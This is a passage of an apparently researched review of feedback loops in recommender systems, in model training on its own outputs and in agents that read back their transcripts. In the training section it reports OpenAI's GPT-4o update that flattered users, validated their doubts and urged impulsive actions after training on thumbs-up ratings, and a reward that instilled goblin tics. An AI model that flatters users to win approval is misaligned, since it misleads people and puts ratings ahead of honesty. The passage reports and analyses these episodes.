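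The newer study also followed each adoption rate month by month. The individual Gini rose over time under every algorithm and on both datasets, which means that individual diversity fell. A higher adoption rate gave users a lower Gini at the start, but the rise afterwards was similar. Some invented figures show how both results can be true:

| Adoption rate | Gini at the start | Gini after two years |
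|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

At the end, people who always follow recommendations are more diverse than people who never do (0.45 against 0.60), but both groups are less diverse than when they started.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what individuals consume, but they go too far in calling the apparent gain in diversity illusory. The end-of-run comparison is the right way to measure the effect of recommendations, because it compares people who follow them with people who don't at the same point in time. Following one group through time mixes that effect with everything else that changes.

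The narrowing in this simulation occurred even at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignored every recommendation, so the algorithm can't have caused it there. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40 per cent of the options from the items the user had consumed most and another 40 per cent from the most popular items overall. This rule created a feedback loop through habit and popularity, even without a recommender.

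Part of the measured effect may come from the Gini coefficient itself. Someone who buys five different things, including coffee, once each has a Gini of 0. If they then buy coffee five more times, it rises to 0.4, even though they bought no less of anything else. The Gini also ignores how many different items a person consumes, so someone who plays only two songs, equally often, scores 0. Barlacchi and colleagues note that under one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini on Last.fm fell because people spread their listening more evenly across music they already knew, not because they explored new music.

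The simulation gives clearer evidence that recommendations can concentrate demand on popular items, although the effect depends heavily on the algorithm and the market. In the Amazon simulation, the Gini coefficient for the whole population's purchases rose from 0.71 when no one used SpectralCF's recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. In one example, raising adoption from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36 per cent and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent. Under ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, some of the extra purchases went to less popular products instead.

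On Last.fm, where listeners' histories overlapped much less, concentration changed little with the adoption rate. In both markets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that the loop was approaching a limit.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

The simulated users behaved as the researchers programmed them to. Luo and colleagues studied real users in a randomised experiment on the Chinese video platform. For the platform, 28 celebrities recorded short, friendly videos reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores for users in the treatment group. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

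The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and ran the campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues drew a random sample of 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group. The two halves had used the app almost equally in the week before the experiment.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Part of the difference lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The figures below come from a separate week-by-week analysis, so those for the campaign period differ slightly from the ones above.

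| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no clear effect |

These averages cover the whole treatment group, but only 18.5 per cent of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that among people who received a reminder because of the boost, late-night use rose by 93 per cent and total use by 13.5 per cent. That is a large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds among the roughly 3,000 videos a typical user would have received during the campaign.

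The increase in late-night use is unlikely to be due to chance. In the weekly analysis, it was about 15 standard errors above zero during the campaign and remained clearly above zero for all eight weeks afterwards. The lasting increase in total use is less certain, at about two standard errors in most weeks. As expected, the boost made no difference to people who never opened the app at night. It also made no difference to time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control.

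#### How a reminder could change the feed

Luo and colleagues propose that the boost supplied data the recommender had been missing. Before the campaign, the system underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so their ordinary behaviour revealed little about this interest. Since changing a recommendation policy has downsides, the system would keep the old policy unless new data moved its estimate far enough. The *inaction zone* is the researchers' term for the range of estimates too close to the old one to trigger a change.

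In their model, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

The weight ω is larger when the data are more informative. Suppose celebrity videos would ideally make up 50 per cent of a user's feed, but the system's estimate is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the system changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 10 percentage points. With little exposure, ω might be 0.1, so the estimate rises to 14 per cent and the feed stays the same. If the boost raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 30 per cent and the feed changes. The change lasts after the boost ends, and the user watches more because the videos suit them better.

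On this account, the loop corrected a wrong estimate of taste. It had previously kept the estimate wrong, because a low estimate led to little exposure and therefore little data.

"Correct" here refers to what people will watch. Luo and colleagues did not measure wellbeing. A feed that keeps someone up until 3 a.m. may closely match their viewing habits but not be what they would want on reflection.

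#### Evidence for the mechanism

The main rival explanations concern users instead of the algorithm. The celebrities might have persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, or the reminders might have interested people because they were new. Luo and colleagues argue that such effects should have faded when the campaign ended and appeared only near the reminder videos.

Instead, the feed changed across many categories, and the changes lasted. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's share of recommendations about games was 3.9 per cent higher in relative terms than the control group's, while the share about anime was 2.5 per cent higher and the share about books 2.4 per cent lower. Games, for example, went from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of the feed. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in the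 feeds of its keenest viewers before the experiment.

People watched a larger fraction of the videos they received in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relationship to how closely the category was linked to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content and similar entertainment, the increase should have been largest in those categories. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to better choices of videos within each category. They acknowledge that a stronger general attachment to the platform could also explain it, although the unchanged use of live streams counts against that.

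Some of the other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Luo and colleagues expected the biggest changes among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The share of celebrity entertainment also rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, far less than the share of games did. This is odd, because if the boost had revealed a hidden interest in celebrities, we might expect celebrity content to gain the most.

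#### What randomisation leaves open

Randomisation shows that the boost increased use, but not why the increase lasted, because the platform did not vary what the recommender could learn from the resulting viewing. A third group could have received the boost while the recommender ignored what they watched during the campaign. If their late-night use had also stayed high, something other than the algorithm's learning would have to explain it.

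Habit is the most obvious possible explanation, since people who stay up late for a week may continue to do so. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns but would not reshape their feeds. But the ranking score takes the time of day into account, so more viewing at 2 a.m. could itself change the mix of recommended videos.

The treatment and control groups also shared a recommender. If the treatment group's behaviour changed the shared parts of the model, the control group's feeds would have changed too, making the measured difference smaller. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect this spillover to be limited, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history.

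Between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, the effect on late-night use shrank by about 9 per cent a week. If the feedback loop alone sustained the effect, its gain would be roughly 0.9 per week, enough to amplify the initial change without causing runaway growth. If habit also helped sustain the effect, the algorithm's contribution would be smaller.

### Audits that separate recommendations from preferences

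The sleep-reminder experiment shows that a small change in recommendations can have lasting effects. It does not show whether recommenders push people further in directions they already lean, which is the usual worry about political videos on YouTube.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that two older kinds of study could not answer this question. Some researchers had bots or people follow recommendations by a fixed rule, and found that the recommendations were politically biased. But this method can't show whether real users would have watched more moderate videos without the recommender. Others tracked what real users watched, without seeing what YouTube had recommended, and found that their consumption of radical content did not increase over time on average.

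Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took the viewing histories of 125 real YouTube users, 32 who watched mostly centrist news and 93 who watched far-right content. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

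On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. A further experiment with far-left viewers had similar results. Following recommendations had no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos the bots watched.

To test how quickly recommendations adapt, the researchers also switched bots with a far-right history to copying a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 steps. Bots that kept watching far-right videos continued to get partisan recommendations in the sidebar.

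YouTube's recommendations therefore follow a viewer's political leaning, but the loop did not run away in this experiment. A bot that always takes the top recommendation is an extreme case, because no human preference interrupts the loop. If the gain had been above 1, these bots should have moved to increasingly partisan videos, but they moved towards the centre.

The finding has limits. YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content, so the results don't show how the earlier system behaved. The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop viewing histories. The people whose histories they copied had been using YouTube with its recommendations, so those histories don't show what a person would watch without a recommender.

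More importantly, bots have no tastes to change, so the experiment can show how the recommender responds to a given viewing pattern, but not whether months of recommendations would change a person's tastes.

According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), existing audits often mix a platform's response to what users do with its response to profile information, such as their declared age. The paper addresses this by changing an account's profile while keeping its behaviour the same.

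### Turning a feed on and off

Researchers have tested whether recommendations change people's attitudes by altering real users' feeds and surveying them afterwards. Several of these experiments found little effect. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two on Facebook and Instagram, both published in 2023. One reduced the content people saw from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced the number of reshared posts. Neither made opinions less polarised. Bocconi University's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* describes a related study during the 2020 American election, which found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

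These results could mean that the algorithm doesn't affect attitudes, or that it had already affected them and a few weeks without it were not enough to reverse the change. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the effects of switching feeds in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Before the experiment, some had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

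Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them use X more. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

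The researchers found that the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative content and showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets. People who used it began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still affected what people saw.

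This feedback loop differs from the usual picture, in which an algorithm exaggerates whatever each user already likes. The content analysis found a push in one political direction. When users followed accounts they had been shown, temporary exposure became a lasting change in their feeds. The sleep reminders may have had a similar effect by changing the platform's estimates of users' tastes.

Audits that use a chronological feed as a neutral baseline can miss part of a recommender's effect. For example, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compared the first 50 tweets in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same accounts, twice a day, around the 2022 American midterm elections. This comparison shows what the algorithm adds on a given day, but if a person followed some accounts because of earlier recommendations, the chronological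 feed already includes part of the algorithm's effect.

The X and Facebook results don't necessarily conflict. They come from different platforms, years and algorithms, and turning the algorithm off, the part of the X experiment most like the Facebook one, also had little effect. But the X result weakens the earlier findings as evidence that feed algorithms are harmless.

Researchers can also re-rank a feed without the platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could reorder or replace posts on Facebook, X and Reddit using one of five alternative algorithms. The researchers recorded what participants saw and did, and surveyed their attitudes several times. Measuring these separately lets researchers distinguish a change in exposure from a change in behaviour or opinion.

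Even then, most participants have used recommender systems for years. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that users' preferences already reflect the systems they have used. The paper proposes inferring a person's original tastes from their early behaviour, then estimating how those tastes would have developed under a different system. This estimate depends on a model of how tastes change, which is itself in dispute. A platform could reduce the influence of earlier recommendations by randomising new users' feeds from their first day, but most of these users would still arrive with tastes influenced by other platforms.

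## How do a model's own outputs return to it through training?

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal in training. It suggests that the habit then grew because OpenAI trained later models on text that earlier ones had written. OpenAI could inspect its own training data, but the evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward signal's role.

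### The goblins

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

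A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses did.

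The playful instructions explain part of this, and training explains more. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI designed one of its reward signals to encourage the Nerdy style. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

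OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in answers written with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them.

OpenAI then describes how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward makes goblins more common in the answers a model writes during training. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses. The next model learns to imitate everything in those examples, including the goblins.

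OpenAI measured most of this sequence but inferred the last step. It counted words in live traffic, compared reward scores and tracked the spread during training. It also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it does not say how many, and it reports no experiment comparing models trained with and without those examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Either reused text or the reward itself could explain that, since GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause.

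In the round-by-round model from the first section, the reward is a lasting push, d, and the reuse of text supplies the gain, g. Either can make each model mention goblins more than the last. One way to separate their effects would be to remove only the reward and see how long the habit lasts afterwards. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time, which was sensible but leaves the size of the loop unknown.

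The company also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had been trained without the training changes, so the company added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

Filtering works only if someone knows what to look for. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A habit of tone or reasoning would be much harder to find because there is no keyword to search for.

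### Users' ratings as a reward

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a problem with a different feedback route, in which people's reactions to the model's answers fed back into training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

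This creates a possible amplifying loop. If agreeable answers get more thumbs-up ratings, training on those ratings produces a more agreeable model, which then collects more of them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, changing the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the earlier version on Monday. The ratings probably made the model more agreeable, but the episode doesn't show how much more agreeable a second round of training would have made it.

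The tests before release had looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. A small trial with real users suggested that they liked the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings as one measure, so this one partly measured what the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It has also said that it will test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

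OpenAI saw within two days that the flattering update had gone wrong, but took months to explain why its models mentioned goblins. Users easily noticed flattery on that scale, whereas a single goblin in one answer seemed harmless.

The route proposed for the goblins is a normal part of OpenAI's method. According to the longer statement, the company fine-tunes its models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" before it starts reinforcement learning.

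### Sampling and choosing the likeliest answer

Training a model on its own outputs need not make its biases grow without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) shows that their growth depends largely on how the model chooses its outputs.

Suppose a dataset contains photos of female healthcare workers, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photo of this kind "nurse". If people post as many machine-labelled photos as there were originals, and the developer trains the next model on both sets, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that instead samples its labels at random, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, leaves the share at 67 per cent.

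Sampling is less accurate, at 56 per cent, than always answering "nurse", which is right 67 per cent of the time. Sampling also preserves any bias in the original labels.

To generalise the example, Taori and Hashimoto assume that each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The developer then retrains on everything collected so far. They call a training method *uniformly faithful*, with error δ, if the average bias of a model's outputs always stays within δ of the bias in its training data. "Bias" here can be any average over the outputs, such as the share of nurses. They proved that the model's bias then never departs from that of the human data by more than

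δ × (m + k)/m

The limit on the model's bias follows from the equilibrium formula in the first section, d/(1 − g). The gain g is k/(m + k), the share of new examples that the model labels, because one unit of bias in the model returns as that many units in the new data. Each new fit can add up to δ of bias, which acts as the lasting push d. If models label 80 per cent of new examples, the gain is 0.8 and the limit is 5δ. At 50 per cent, the limit is 2δ. If people stop adding labels altogether, the gain reaches 1 and there is no limit.

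Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three controlled experiments. The first used synthetic images, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points with 80 per cent model-labelled data, and by 0.3 points with 50 per cent. These rises are smaller than the nurse example might suggest for a classifier that always gives its most likely label. This may be because some neural networks that fit their training data very closely behave like samplers, in that their guesses on difficult images reproduce the mix of labels they learned from. The models' accuracy improved over the rounds as the dataset grew tenfold, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the rise in dog labels.

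The second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, and the model had to label who was doing what. For activities with more women than men, the human labels were 70 per cent female and the first model's were 90 per cent. With δ at 20 points, the bound is above 100 per cent for either mix of data, so it does not constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the female share had reached 97 per cent when 80 per cent of the data was model-labelled, and 95 per cent when half was. For activities with more men, the female share fell quickly.

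For text, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, to complete sentences. Models wrote 80 per cent of the new data in each round. The researchers compared sampling with beam search, a method that searches for the most likely whole continuation. They counted toxic completions, and they counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text.

| Measure | Human text | First model | Last model |
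|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Beam search moved further from the human text on both measures, although for toxicity this meant the text became less toxic. Its quotation marks exceeded the bound, but the bound does not apply to beam search, which does not meet the faithfulness condition. Deliberately overfitting the model so that it behaved more like a sampler cut the final count from 5.7 to 0.8, but the overfitted model wrote less coherent text and copied its training data more often.

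*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) analyses models that generate at low temperature, a setting that favours likely outputs over unlikely ones. In its idealised loop, a single output almost always ends up dominating the data, even if each round adds a limited amount of outside data.

The bound assumes that people post model outputs without choosing among them, that human data never change, and that the developer wants the model to imitate its data. The last assumption doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to move outputs away from the training data towards whatever scores well. The goblin reward would count as a large δ, so the bound would allow a large bias.

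Developers worried about this kind of loop before ChatGPT existed. Taori and Hashimoto mention in their 2022 preprint that Google researchers started watermarking machine translations because they feared their translation model was training on its own output.

### Model collapse

A model that trains only on its own samples loses information, even if it samples perfectly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model first loses the rare cases in its data, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

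Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose one training sentence in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions the disease. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences would have no examples of the disease and could not reintroduce it.

The loss of variety can be calculated for a normal distribution (the bell curve). If 20 numbers are drawn from one with a variance of 1, their variance around their own mean is 0.95 on average, because they lie closer to that mean than to the true centre. A new curve is fitted with the sample's mean and variance, 20 new numbers are drawn from it, and the next curve is fitted to those alone. Each round keeps 95 per cent of the variance on average, so about 60 per cent is left after 10 rounds and less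 than 1 per cent after 100.

Dividing by 19 instead of 20 corrects the 0.95, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Something similar happens to gamblers when each bet multiplies their money by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average outcome stays the same, but one win and one loss leave three-quarters of the stake, so nearly every gambler eventually goes broke.

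The position of the curve also drifts. Each model is trained on data centred on its predecessor's average, so any error in that average carries over in full (a gain of 1). Each new sample adds further error, and nothing in the loop corrects it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, training each generation on text generated by the one before. Perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 34 after training on real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original data. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

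The researchers generated the text with beam search, which favours likely outputs, and they also discarded the old data. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much of the damage each choice caused.

### Adding to the old data or replacing it

Developers usually keep their old data when they collect more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that model collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

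Suppose each round adds 20 numbers drawn from the latest bell curve to all the earlier data, then fits a new curve to the total. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data when it is added, and the hundredth makes up a hundredth. Each batch still introduces a sampling error, but with less and less weight, and the errors add up to a finite amount.

| Number of fits | Variance left, replacing old data | Variance left, adding to old data |
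|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.92 |

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if developers start with n real examples and then add only synthetic ones, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value, which is 0.90 for n = 20. But the error never shrinks either, and after a million synthetic numbers the model is slightly worse than it was after the first 20 real ones.

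Their main result covers a more realistic case, where every new batch mixes real and synthetic data that nobody can tell apart. For a normal distribution, the fitted model converges to the true distribution if a fixed share of each batch, however small, is real. It also converges if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

Reducing the error can take far more data when most of each batch is synthetic. With less than half of each batch synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. At 90 per cent synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99 per cent about a million billion times as much. In a pool of a million examples made up of batches that are 90 to 95 per cent synthetic, identifying and discarding the synthetic examples would improve accuracy as much as having about 1,000 times as many real examples.

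The error can also rise before it falls. Turgeman and Tirer's simulations began with 20 real examples and added ten each round. With 90 per cent synthetic data, the squared error grew by a quarter before it started to shrink. A team that stopped early could mistake the temporary rise for collapse.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on its own pictures mixed with real ones. The results broadly matched the theory. With no new real images, quality never improved on its starting level but stayed within bounds, and more real images brought faster improvement. With a high synthetic share, though, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

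*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the normal distribution. It found that adding a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse when all the other data come from the model. Using prior knowledge in the fit can have the same effect. King's College London went further in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), saying that one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases", but noted that the team had yet to test the idea on larger neural networks. A model that avoids collapse may still be far from accurate, as the rates for 99 per cent synthetic data show.

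These results make the most alarming forecasts of collapse less plausible, because those forecasts depend on real data disappearing from training. Synthetic data can still be harmful, however. A growing share of web text comes from models, and a developer who collects web text without sorting it may be paying for data from which a model learns very little.

The proofs about accumulation also assume that models generate by sampling, so that errors are random and partly cancel. But a reward that favours goblins pushes the model's outputs in the same direction every time, so keeping the old data would dilute its effect without cancelling it.

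### Recent tests on language models

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that training a model on its own outputs can change its confidence before it causes the loss of accuracy or variety that researchers have long described as collapse. In each of five rounds, they had a model with 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its answers. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. They had calibrated the starting model so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but after the five rounds its confidence was 4.9 points too high. Among the fifth of answers it was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80 per cent.

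A model can train on its own samples without growing more confident. If it gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, a large enough sample contains them in the same proportions, and fitting that sample leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to two ordinary design choices that shift these proportions.

The larger effect came from training on each answer twice, which was the standard procedure and pulled the model towards the one answer it had happened to sample. The rest came from truncated sampling, a common setting that removes the least likely tokens at each step. The setting used here always selects a token with a probability of 95 per cent or more. There was such a token at 73 per cent of steps at the start and 90 per cent after five rounds. Truncation therefore removed more variety as the model became more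 confident, forming an amplifying loop within the larger one.

The standard procedure reduced the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their uncertainty, by 60 per cent over four rounds. Training on each answer only once and sampling without truncation kept entropy flat. The researchers ran that combination only once, but the result agrees with the theory, and neither change requires extra resources.

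Another remedy changes which tokens the model learns from. *ForTIFAI* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) proposes a training loss that ignores any token the model already predicts with high confidence. Its reasoning is that models tend to write text they assign high probability to, so a machine probably wrote those tokens. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, the new loss delayed failure by a factor of 2.3, where failure meant scoring below 75 per cent on questions about the training text.

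The paper's broader benchmarks support that claim less well. On Wikipedia text, a Llama model's average score fell over five rounds from 65.9 to 59.4 per cent with the ordinary loss, and from 67.8 to 61.1 per cent with the new one. The new loss was better throughout, but the decline was about the same size. On a mixed dataset, its lead grew from 1.8 to 2.6 points. *ForTIFAI* gives the overall delay as 2.3 times in its abstract but 1.7 times in its conclusion.

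Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss in their own loop and found that it kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers, the standard defence against collapse, made the model underconfident by 19 points. They could correct most of this afterwards by rescaling its confidence, without using any correct answers for comparison.

When Sumit and colleagues trained a model on the more confident half of each round's answers, it ended 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it almost calibrated. This is plausible because the filter trains the model on the answers it was already surest of. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and that a model can prevent this by keeping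 only outputs it is confident about. However, Sumit and colleagues tested a simpler filter than the one in the proof, and only once.

Studies have disagreed about whether a model can improve by training on its own text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) put OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, through several rounds of further training on their own text. Neither their perplexity nor their performance on tasks improved, whatever the size of the model. The paper attributes the gains reported in other studies to outside information that people bring in when they design the process, for instance through how they filter the text. The quality of that information then matters a great deal. The Nerdy reward and the thumbs-up ratings also came from outside the model, but the reward taught it to mention goblins and the ratings taught it to flatter users.

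## What happens when an agent or chatbot reads back its own earlier outputs?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token joins the text that the model reads to produce the next one. Before every reply, a chatbot's software usually sends the model the whole transcript, including the model's earlier replies. An agent's software does the same with the agent's actions and their results. A mistake in the first answer is therefore part of the input to the tenth. This loop involves no training, and it ends when the task does, unless something saves the text for a later task.

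An agent has to read its earlier outputs to follow a plan over several steps. But training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct replies are 12 and then 7.

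In the main test, all but the two smallest of the seven models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on.

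Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer, or because it contained more and more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. When all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which shows an effect of length. When more of the replies were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the context was the same length. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*.

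Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as more mistakes were added to it. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including patterns of mistakes.

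### A constant error rate and a rising one

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p to the power t. That chance falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, it drops below half at step 69. With 99.5 per cent, it drops below half at step 139, so a small gain in accuracy can double the length of task a model can complete.

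Under self-conditioning, a model's errors are not independent. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of error when its last ten answers are correct, and each wrong answer among those ten adds 9 percentage points. Each mistake raises the chance of error for the next ten answers, so it directly causes 0.9 further mistakes on average, a gain of 0.9. By the equilibrium formula, the error rate approaches 1 per cent/(1 − 0.9), or 10 per cent.

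| Turn | Error rate without the loop | Error rate with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 8.6% |
| Long run | 1% | 10% |

Over the first 100 turns, the model makes about six mistakes on average with the loop and one without it. In both cases, 37 per cent of runs have no mistakes, because this loop cannot start until the model makes its first mistake. A benchmark that counts only flawless runs would therefore miss self-conditioning. For the same reason, self-conditioning can explain why the 32-billion-parameter model made more mistakes after its first one, but not why the first came so early.

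### What weakened the loop

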